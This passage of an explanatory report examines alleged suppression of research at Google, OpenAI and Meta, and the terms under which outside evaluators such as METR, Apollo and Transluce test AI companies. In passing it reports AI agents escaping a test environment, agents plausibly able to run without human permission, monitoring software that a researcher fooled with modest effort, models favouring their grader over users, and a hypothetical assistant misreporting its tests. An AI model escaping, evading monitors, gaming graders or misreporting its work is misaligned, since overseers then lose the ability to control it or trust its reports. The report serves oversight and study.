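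Gebru replied that she would leave after a transition period unless Google met certain conditions, such as naming everyone it had consulted. Google said it accepted her resignation and ended her employment immediately. It also cited an email in which she had told colleagues that their diversity work made no difference. She says Google fired her. More than 5,300 people, including over 2,200 Google employees, signed a letter of protest, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised to look into what had happened.

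The paper came out anyway, and Google's intervention made it famous. The conference reviewers, who didn't know the authors' names, had finished their main reviews before the story broke, and the conference accepted the paper in December. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru et al., 2021) lists only four authors. According to the acknowledgments, seven people did the work and an employer required some of them to remove their names, so three got no credit as authors. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, appears as "Shmitchell". Google dismissed her the following February, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

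### Satrajit Chatterjee and the chip-design paper

Satrajit Chatterjee's case is about computer chips, not AI safety, but it is relevant because Google staff tried to publish evidence against a result that Google was promoting.

In April 2020, Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie announced an AI system that decides where to place the components of a chip. They wrote that it took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat existing ones, while human experts take weeks. *Nature* published a version of the work in June 2021. Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager, had the job of assessing whether Google could sell the technology, and his team tested it against rival tools.

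The fullest account of those tests is Chatterjee's lawsuit, *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023). He swore to its contents, but it gives only his side. According to Chatterjee, the tests in summer 2020 gave mixed results, and his team wrote in an internal slide deck that commercial tools were competitive with Google's. He says the team also found that, in the original comparisons, Mirhoseini and Goldie's group had tuned its own system for each chip but left rival tools on their default settings. More than a third of the runs with one rival tool had failed to finish, he says, and the group had counted them as wins for Google.

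Chatterjee and several colleagues then wrote a paper called "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement". In it, two simpler methods beat Google's AI, one on a well-known test and the other on Google's own measure, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022), a Reuters story. Google confirmed that it refused to publish the paper and said the work didn't meet its standards. An internal resolution committee also rejected the paper, and the researchers hoped to take the matter to Pichai and the board, according to PYMNTS's *Google Fires Another AI Researcher* (2022), summarizing New York Times reporting. Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022. That month someone posted the draft online anonymously, and two employees confirmed it was genuine. His lawyer said Chatterjee hadn't leaked it.

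Google wouldn't say why it fired Chatterjee. Goldie told the New York Times that he had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation, but his lawyer denied this. Google later claimed that he had admitted suspecting fraud without evidence, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Chatterjee says Google acknowledged in a court declaration that it had disciplined and fired him for raising concerns about fraud. Both claims could be accurate, since an employer can fire someone for making an accusation they can't prove.

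Chatterjee's complaint describes a $120 million cloud-computing deal that Google was discussing with a chip-software firm, which had asked for test data. Chatterjee's supervisor wanted to make clear that the AI didn't win on every design. Goldie answered that they had no evidence either way about how it performed beyond Google's own AI chips, so it was safest not to make claims. Chatterjee presents this as hiding bad news from a customer, but it could also be ordinary caution about something nobody had tested.

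In July 2023 a California judge tentatively allowed Chatterjee's retaliation claims to proceed (The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023)). At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling didn't settle whether Google had misled anyone. Chatterjee also said he was suing over his dismissal, not over Google's refusal to publish.

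Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, had reviewed the *Nature* paper for the journal and written an admiring commentary on it. Meanwhile, he and his colleagues rebuilt the method as best they could and found that human experts typically beat it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). In September 2023, *Nature* warned readers that the paper's performance claims were in question. The next day it retracted Kahng's commentary because he had changed his assessment.

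Google stood by the paper. Goldie and Mirhoseini noted that Google had manufactured several generations of its own AI chips using layouts from the system, a stronger test than most papers face. Their main technical objection to Kahng's study is a serious one, because the system is meant to be trained on other chip designs before it is used on a new one, and Kahng's team could not reproduce that training. Google added that the team had used far less computing power.

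In Communications of the ACM, Patrick Madden, a chip-design specialist at Binghamton University, defended the Kahng study as a sincere best effort made over about a year in contact with Google. He noted that an older program's 30 to 35 percent advantage over Google's method was consistent with the leaked paper. The academics later answered the training objection more directly. A revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) includes runs that start from a pretrained model Google released in August 2024.

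Google says *Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024 and found entirely in the company's favour. The journal removed its warning that September and published an addendum by the authors with the paper. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and long-standing critic, replied that nobody had addressed any of the major concerns. The paper has not been retracted, and the scientific dispute continues.

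Google's refusal to publish "Stronger Baselines" did harm even if the company's researchers are right about the science. If the paper tested the system unfairly, those researchers could have said so in print, and other specialists could have judged their answer. Instead, readers of the *Nature* paper had no access to the internal results for nine months, until the leak.

Google also seems to have applied different standards to the two papers. Madden told Reuters he had never seen a paper in the field without a good point of comparison, and peer review notes show that at least one reviewer had asked for results on standard benchmarks. Google said that comparing the system with a human was more relevant, and that software licences prevented it from mentioning some tests. The favourable paper was published without the usual benchmarks, but the unfavourable one fell short of Google's standards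 even though it included a well-known test. Google's reviewers may have had good reasons in both cases, but they haven't published them, and from outside this looks like selective publication.

### Miles Brundage's reasons for leaving OpenAI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had led its policy research and then advised executives on how ready the company and the world were for much more capable AI. Limits on publishing were one of several connected reasons he gave in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, when he wrote about the industry, and he thought he had finished much of what he had set out to do at OpenAI.

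He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, with so many people reviewing its output from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

Brundage is a good witness because he put his name to the complaint and knew the rules from the inside. His account was restrained. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, noted that Sam Altman was among the people who gave input on drafts of the post. That makes it less likely that Brundage exaggerated, but he may also have left things out.

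The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, drew a stronger conclusion than he did, taking his words to mean that OpenAI was policing his publications too harshly. It linked them to a 2023 episode in which Altman reportedly tried to remove Helen Toner from OpenAI's board because he thought an academic paper she had co-written was too critical of the company. Toner wasn't an employee, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI reviewed staff papers, but it suggests that critical papers could cause trouble with the company's leadership.

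In his post, Brundage doesn't name a paper that OpenAI refused or a finding that it wanted changed. He complains about the time and effort it took to get work through review, which can burden work with welcome or unwelcome results. OpenAI didn't contest his account. A spokesperson said the company was excited to learn from his independent work, and it offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or make it look compromised.

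### Tom Cunningham and OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI's economic research team moved from Brundage's group to Aaron Chatterji, the company's first chief economist, around the time Brundage left. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, resigned in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) cites a December WIRED report that his internal farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

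Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on AI's economic harms, such as job losses, and preferred positive findings. Futurism reports that there were four sources and that at least two members of the team quit over the issue. Futurism and the other outlets were retelling WIRED's story, so they add no independent evidence, and some used stronger language. Futurism, for example, describes the team as acting as a "propaganda arm", which is harsher than the phrase eWeek quotes from Cunningham.

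Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message soon after Cunningham left. He wrote that he didn't think the company should avoid hard subjects, but that OpenAI was "not just a research institution" because it also put AI into the world, and so people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes. A reader could take this as a promise to do more about the problems that researchers find. It could also make it harder to publish a paper that describes harm without offering a remedy, much like the reported rule against publishing a problem without a solution. Kwon's message doesn't establish which of these happened.

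A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team's rigorous analysis covered societal disruption as well as benefits. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political crisis management. The executive responsible for the company's political standing therefore also oversaw the economists measuring whether its products destroy jobs. This gave him a reason to prefer good news, but it doesn't prove that he blocked anything.

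The team did release a finding that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Outsiders can learn little from that figure without knowing what else the team found, because it could come from either an honest study or a policy of releasing only flattering results.

Cunningham now works at METR. His staff page there, *Tom Cunningham*, confirms his former role and says he co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, so he did get at least some work published. In 2026 OpenAI began inviting outside economists to propose studies through its *Economic Research Exchange*. Outsiders might be freer to report bad news, but OpenAI chooses the projects, partly by how well they fit its priorities.

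### Child safety in Meta's virtual reality

The allegations against Meta come from the same industry but concern product safety rather than AI research. They are useful because they involve internal documents and sworn testimony, and because the findings at issue may never have reached a draft.

In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that two current and two former Meta employees had given Congress a large set of documents about children's use of the company's virtual reality headsets. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on young people's safety. They said the lawyers had become more involved after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021, including ones about Instagram's effects on teenagers. According to one slide presentation, researchers could reduce the legal risk of sensitive work by bringing in lawyers,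 so that attorney-client privilege covered the communications, or by writing up their findings more vaguely.

The most specific allegation comes from two researchers who were on a research visit to a family in Germany. They said the mother told them she didn't let her sons interact with strangers in virtual reality, and her teenage son then said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. The researchers said their boss ordered them to delete the recording and the written notes of what the boy had said. Meta's internal report described German families' fear that strangers would groom children, but left out the boy's claim that it had happened. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee the day after the allegation was published.

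Meta denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 the company had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including youth safety. Meta said of the deletion that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent.

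The privacy argument could explain deleting a recording, but it explains the report less well, since saying that one family described an actual incident would identify nobody. The figure of 180 studies shows that Meta allowed research on these subjects, but not how many proposals it turned down or how much its lawyers changed. The lawyers' fear was understandable, because Haugen's leak had shown that studying a harm creates documents that opponents can use. But a company that acts on this fear too strongly will stop studying harm, which is worse for readers than a blocked paper because there is no draft to leak.

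### How strong is each case?

Proving suppression requires evidence of both an action and a motive. The action is well documented in the Google cases, where only the motive is in dispute, but even the action is unclear in the OpenAI cases.

| Case | Best evidence | What the company says | Did the finding come out? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Emails from both sides; published acknowledgments | The paper fell below its standards and skipped proper review | Yes, without three authors' names | Attempted suppression, probable |
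| Chatterjee | Google's confirmation; leaked draft | The paper didn't meet its standards | Yes, through a leak | Blocked; suppression plausible |
| Brundage | His own signed account | Doesn't contest it | He named no finding | Burdensome review, not suppression |
| Cunningham | Anonymous sources; internal messages | Denies it and says research has expanded | Nobody named a finding | One side's word |
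| Meta | Internal documents; sworn testimony | Denies it and cites privacy law | Partly, through Congress | Softening and deletion alleged; disputed |

The Gebru case gets the higher grade of the two Google disputes because Google's objections to the paper don't explain its demand about names. In Chatterjee's case, an honest reviewer could have thought the critique was weak, as Google's researchers still do. The grade for Cunningham could change if someone came forward with a draft that OpenAI had refused.

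None of the five is a simple case of delay. Chatterjee's results reached readers about 20 months after his team's first tests, but only because someone leaked them. Google DeepMind's embargo of up to six months is better evidence of delay. The strongest evidence of softened wording is the papers that Google's reviewers asked authors to change in 2020, because reporters could describe what the authors had cut.

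None of the companies disclosed these disputes first. Gebru announced her exit on Twitter, and reporters could read the paper within days because Bender, a tenured professor outside Google, gave them a copy. Chatterjee's results leaked around the time Google fired him. Brundage wrote about his dispute as he was leaving, and WIRED's story appeared three months after Cunningham resigned. Two of the four people who went to Congress had already left Meta.

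None of these accounts include researchers who accepted a refusal to let them publish and kept their jobs, or reviewers who rejected a bad paper for a good reason.

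## Can outside evaluators publish what they find inside a company?

Outside evaluators don't work for the AI company whose models or practices they test, so it can't reassign or dismiss them over an unwelcome paper. But it can refuse them access, and it sets conditions when it grants access. Evaluators have published several critical findings about AI companies in the past year, though the companies still decide how much of the evidence readers see.

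### The bargain

Suppose the maker of the coding assistant chooses an evaluator and invites it to check how often the assistant misreports its tests. The two sides agree on the question and on which models, logs and staff the evaluator may consult. The evaluator's researchers promise confidentiality, run their own tests and send the company a draft report. The contract determines what happens next.

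The evaluator's agreement with the company may let the company veto, delay or redact the report. If the right to redact covers all non-public information, the company can remove results, such as the 6 percent figure, as well as the prompts. The evaluator can negotiate the right to tell readers that the company removed something and whether it mattered to the conclusion.

The scope of the work can matter as much as any of these. If an internal version misreports tests three times as often as the version on sale, an evaluator whose contract covers only the version on sale won't learn of it, so the company won't need to redact it.

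Afterwards, the company decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Both sides know this while they are arguing over the draft.

### From finished models to desks in the office

OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. One of the first evaluators was a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. The team became METR that December. For the next few years, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

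Companies also reported many of the results themselves. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested early and final versions of its o3 model. The company said it described outside findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, and it decided which findings were relevant.

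METR published its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 under its own name, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what they had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of the removals had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers had to trust him on that, but they knew from his list what kind of material was missing. Sato also thought this kind of review was reasonable for a post that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

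Anthropic tried a different arrangement that autumn. It wrote its own argument that its models posed little risk of sabotage, and METR criticised the argument. METR (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on them. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following March, it read the unredacted text and judged the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

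A check on redactions covers only what a company wrote and then removed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on nonpublic evidence, which Anthropic had left out of the report rather than redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate.

METR (2026) still concluded that that report didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR later published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on the differences between the two.

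Early in 2026 METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal model and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and decided its conclusions. One conclusion, as described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission.

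METR worked inside a company for the first time in the same period. One of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and could disable or fool it with modest effort.

The Hugging Face breach in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, strengthened the case for this kind of access. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release.

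To look inside a company, evaluators need training records, monitoring logs and conversations with engineers, nearly all of which companies keep confidential. The better the evaluators' access, the more their conclusions will depend on evidence they can't publish without permission.

### The negotiations over publication rights

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence", and Sam Altman promised them access like an employee's. Outside experts responded with a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, setting out conditions the labs should meet first, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

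In private, however, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the discussions whom Reuters cites in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). According to Stan's summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

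The story about these private talks relies on only two anonymous sources, but the companies' replies confirm part of it. Anthropic said the account didn't fit all of its work, because evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and findings and decide what to publish. But it said it has to approve a new firm's reports until that firm knows Anthropic's models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said its cuts normally cover confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

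Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters and already in use at some labs, that allows evaluators to publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that description is accurate, practice varied more than the sources described, though it isn't clear when evaluators could do this.

The companies' main fear was that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable, because thieves target even careful evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

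However, the remedies under discussion would have drawbacks for readers. One idea was for company staff to observe the evaluators at work, which might make engineers less candid about problems. Another was to bar evaluators from working inside more than one lab at a time. This would make it harder to compare companies from the inside, which only outsiders with access to several of them can do.

Redaction is difficult even when everyone acts in good faith. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, knowing how much computing power was used to train a model would help competitors, but it is also a good clue to the model's capabilities.

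### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the terms at length, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

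Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

Anthropic compared METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The working arrangements are similar, but METR lacks the examiners' power. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by Anthropic's invitation.

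Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI arm, Faculty, was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. They get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic must approve new firms' reports, which amounts to a veto and is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. Its reason is that a newcomer may misread a test. That is a good reason for the company to see a draft and publish a reply if it disagrees, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic needs to approve the report.

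OpenAI named its four pilot evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training.

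Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

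Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about internal-only models. Apollo's argument for giving outside evaluators access is strongest for these models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its users, the committee would learn of it, but the public would find out only if OpenAI disclosed it.

Apollo's agreement has a different limit, described in Apollo posts quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the coding example, if an engineer mentioned over lunch that an older version also misreported tests, the evaluator could publish that only if she found the logs or the company confirmed it. The rule keeps unverified remarks out of published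 reports, but it also lets the company keep out some true ones. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Firms new to Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | None | Anthropic signs off reports | None over whole reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Set categories, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model design | Possible through sign-off | Confidential information, including intellectual property |
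| Delay | None reported | Possible through sign-off | OpenAI can request one |
| Right to disclose redactions | Yes, and to call them unjustified | None reported | Apollo and Transluce can say how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Payment | METR takes no fee | Anthropic pays Faculty | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |

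NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot gives evaluators much less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but urged OpenAI to treat the pilot as a step toward the original pledge. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

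### Three reports and their missing evidence

The first test of these arrangements came in August 2026, before either company had announced its new terms. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems that may misbehave, published their investigation of how OpenAI's agents acted in the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood edited the report after OpenAI commented on it.

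A company's comments on a draft can lead evaluators to correct a misread log, remove a secret or soften a conclusion, and readers can't tell which happened unless they know what changed. The best model for handling such edits is METR's May review of Anthropic's report. Both versions of the review are public, and an appendix lists the differences. This takes evaluators almost no extra work. They may be unable to publish the first version if it contains something that really is confidential, but they can still say which conclusions changed.

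METR's review of 20 October 2026 assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Some of the examples that shaped this judgement don't appear in the public version. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who had only the public evidence would have viewed the monitoring too favourably, and they could correct this only because METR was free to say that the private examples were less favourable. They still couldn't tell whether the monitoring was slightly or much weaker.

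METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, had much more of its evidence redacted. METR had assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster.

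METR was allowed to say that this had happened, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the content. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together.

Anthropic's reason for redacting is stronger here than in most cases. Competitors would most like to copy its methods for speeding up research with AI, and Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace of development. But the terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information in the assessment, whereas the arrangement it announced on 15 October limits redactions to narrow categories. The assessment may have run under an earlier agreement, but if it didn't, the categories aren't narrow in practice.

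METR published an awkward finding despite the redactions. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What readers can still check

Readers of the November assessment can't check how METR got from its evidence to its conclusion. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, because another expert might have read it differently. The conclusion doesn't rest on one clear measurement, so METR is asking readers to trust its judgement as well as its reporting.

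Vague wording is a particular problem. If the evaluator writes that the coding assistant "rarely" misreports its tests, and the company redacts the numbers, a customer who sends the assistant a thousand tasks a week can't tell whether to expect 60 false reports or six.

An evaluator helped to expose a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of its own figures. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly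 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the company thought it was. METR's comparison used non-public text, so Anthropic could have blocked it, but it didn't.

Readers can also compare redactions with the reasons given for them. Removing a training method fits Anthropic's stated concern about helping competitors, but removing a count of monitoring failures would fit it poorly. METR's table allows a rough check of this kind, which would be impossible if METR could only say that the company had removed some material.

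Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test part of the reasoning themselves. METR's October judgement depended mainly on limits to what the models could do, and other researchers can look for those limits in the released versions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests are especially useful when the original results are confidential, because others can run them later on another model and see whether the pattern holds.

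A method from computer security could help with findings that evaluators can't yet publish. Anthropic already publishes hashes of software flaws that it can't yet describe. An evaluator could likewise publish a hash of its unredacted report, so that if the company later released the report, anyone could confirm that nobody had altered it. This wouldn't help readers now, but it would make misdescribing the evidence riskier for both the company and the evaluator.

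### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent, meaning they hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on the financial part of that standard. It doesn't charge AI companies for evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, so it would not go out of business if a company stopped working with it.

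The other evaluators vary in how independent they are. Anthropic pays Faculty, and according to the headline of an earlier article in The Next Web, the company acknowledged in the same announcement that this isn't how it should work. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to reporting in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire turned it down, which is a good sign that it wants to stay separate. But its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work is legitimate, but it isn't an outside check.

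Apollo Research has repeatedly done research jointly with OpenAI, and it offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so it may one day want to sell to the companies it tests. But the joint research has produced unwelcome results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites a finding that, as training went on, models increasingly favoured what their grader wanted over what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for. OpenAI is also named on that work.

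Social ties are harder to assess than fees. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended about $1.5 million for ARC, the group that METR later split off from. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, as did Tom Cunningham, the economist who resigned in 2025 after complaining about the company's research.

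None of this shows that anyone changed a finding, and some of it is an advantage, since people who have left a company often know best where to look. It more likely affects which questions people ask. METR and the companies' safety teams share an interest in catastrophic risks from powerful models. Most of them would consider it minor if a coding assistant misreported 6 percent of its tests, although many customers would rather know about that.

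Evaluators' dependence on companies for access seems a more serious weakness than funding or friendship. Companies choose who tests them, and they can decline even a government's request. In September, Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). An evaluator who is too harsh could wait a long time for an answer to her next request, and she would have no way to appeal.

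There is little public evidence that this has made METR less outspoken. It published its harsh review of Anthropic's misalignment claims five days after the company announced the new access, and said within weeks that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. OpenAI invited METR back in November, even though it had dismissed the employee who was METR's technical contact. But this evidence covers only one unusually well-funded evaluator, at a time when both companies were publicly promising openness. It can't show what smaller firms leave out of their reports, or which evaluators the companies never approached.

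METR has said that it never meant to claim to have audited companies or to provide meaningful oversight, and that it didn't want people to assume it would warn them about anything worrying inside the labs. Readers who treat a METR report as a certificate of safety are therefore reading more into it than METR claims.

Evaluators have started to write down the conditions they require. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Apollo demands what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under its agreement, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

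Shared minimum standards matter because companies can choose their evaluators. If one evaluator refuses to work under a veto and another accepts, the company can hire the second and still tell the public that outsiders have examined its models. A standard makes that choice visible if the evaluator reports whether it met the standard, but it doesn't prevent the choice. Anthropic's sign-off right, for example, applies to new firms, which are the evaluators least able to refuse such a clause.

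## What changes when a researcher holds a university post and a company job?

Outside evaluators need an AI company's invitation, but a professor who also works there has an employee's access. Unlike employees who depend on the company for their jobs, she has a second employer. If she has tenure, losing the company job would not end her career, so she should be well placed to publish an unwelcome finding. But she also receives a salary, and often shares, from the company that the finding would embarrass.

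*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) treats any academic with a company affiliation as having a conflict of interest by definition. Under its definition, a conflict exists when other people rely on someone's judgement and she has an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. She may never act on that interest, but people arguing about dual affiliation often take "she has a conflict" to mean "she is biased".

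### The arrangements

Dual affiliation means holding a university post and a company post at the same time. Academics can also work with companies in several other ways, and the company's control over their papers varies a lot depending on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who pays most of her salary | What the company can usually review |
|---|---|---|
| Split appointment | Both, in agreed shares | Work she does in company time or with company material |
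| Leave of absence | The company | Nearly everything she writes about her work during the leave |
| Consulting | The university | The consulting work, and anything that draws on confidential information from it |
| Visiting post | Either | Work from the visit, and whatever else the visitor's agreement covers |
| Company-funded student or laboratory | The university | Whatever the funding contract allows, which may be nothing |
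| Board seat | The university | None of her research as a matter of routine, but she owes the company loyalty and confidentiality |

Researchers with split appointments divide their time in very different ways. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) that the company's dual affiliates usually spent 20, 50 or 80 percent of their time there. Carnegie Mellon University announced that year that two of its robotics professors, Jessica Hodgins and Abhinav Gupta, would work part-time for Facebook and keep their teaching and research duties. Jitendra Malik of Berkeley spent most of his time at Facebook and kept a part-time university post to advise students.

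Aleksander Madry was on leave from MIT when OpenAI put him in charge of its new preparedness team in October 2023. Zico Kolter, who ran Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and soon chaired its Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can now take disagreements over its findings to that committee.

Dual affiliations can also lead to new partnerships between universities and companies. In 2019 Berkeley set up a research programme with Facebook, Amazon, Google, Samsung and Wave Computing, and everyone involved expected the results to be public. Facebook AI (2019) credited dual-affiliated professors with greatly helping to create the programme.

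### A professor who spends four days a week at the company

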